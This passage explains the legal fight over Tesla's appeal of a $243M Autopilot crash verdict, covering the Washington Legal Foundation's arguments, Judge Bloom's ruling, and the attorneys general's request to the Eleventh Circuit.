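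In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation supports Tesla's appeal and stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That finding alone doesn't rule out punishing Tesla, since the driver and the company could both have behaved badly. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, bears more directly on whether punitive damages are justified.

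In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.
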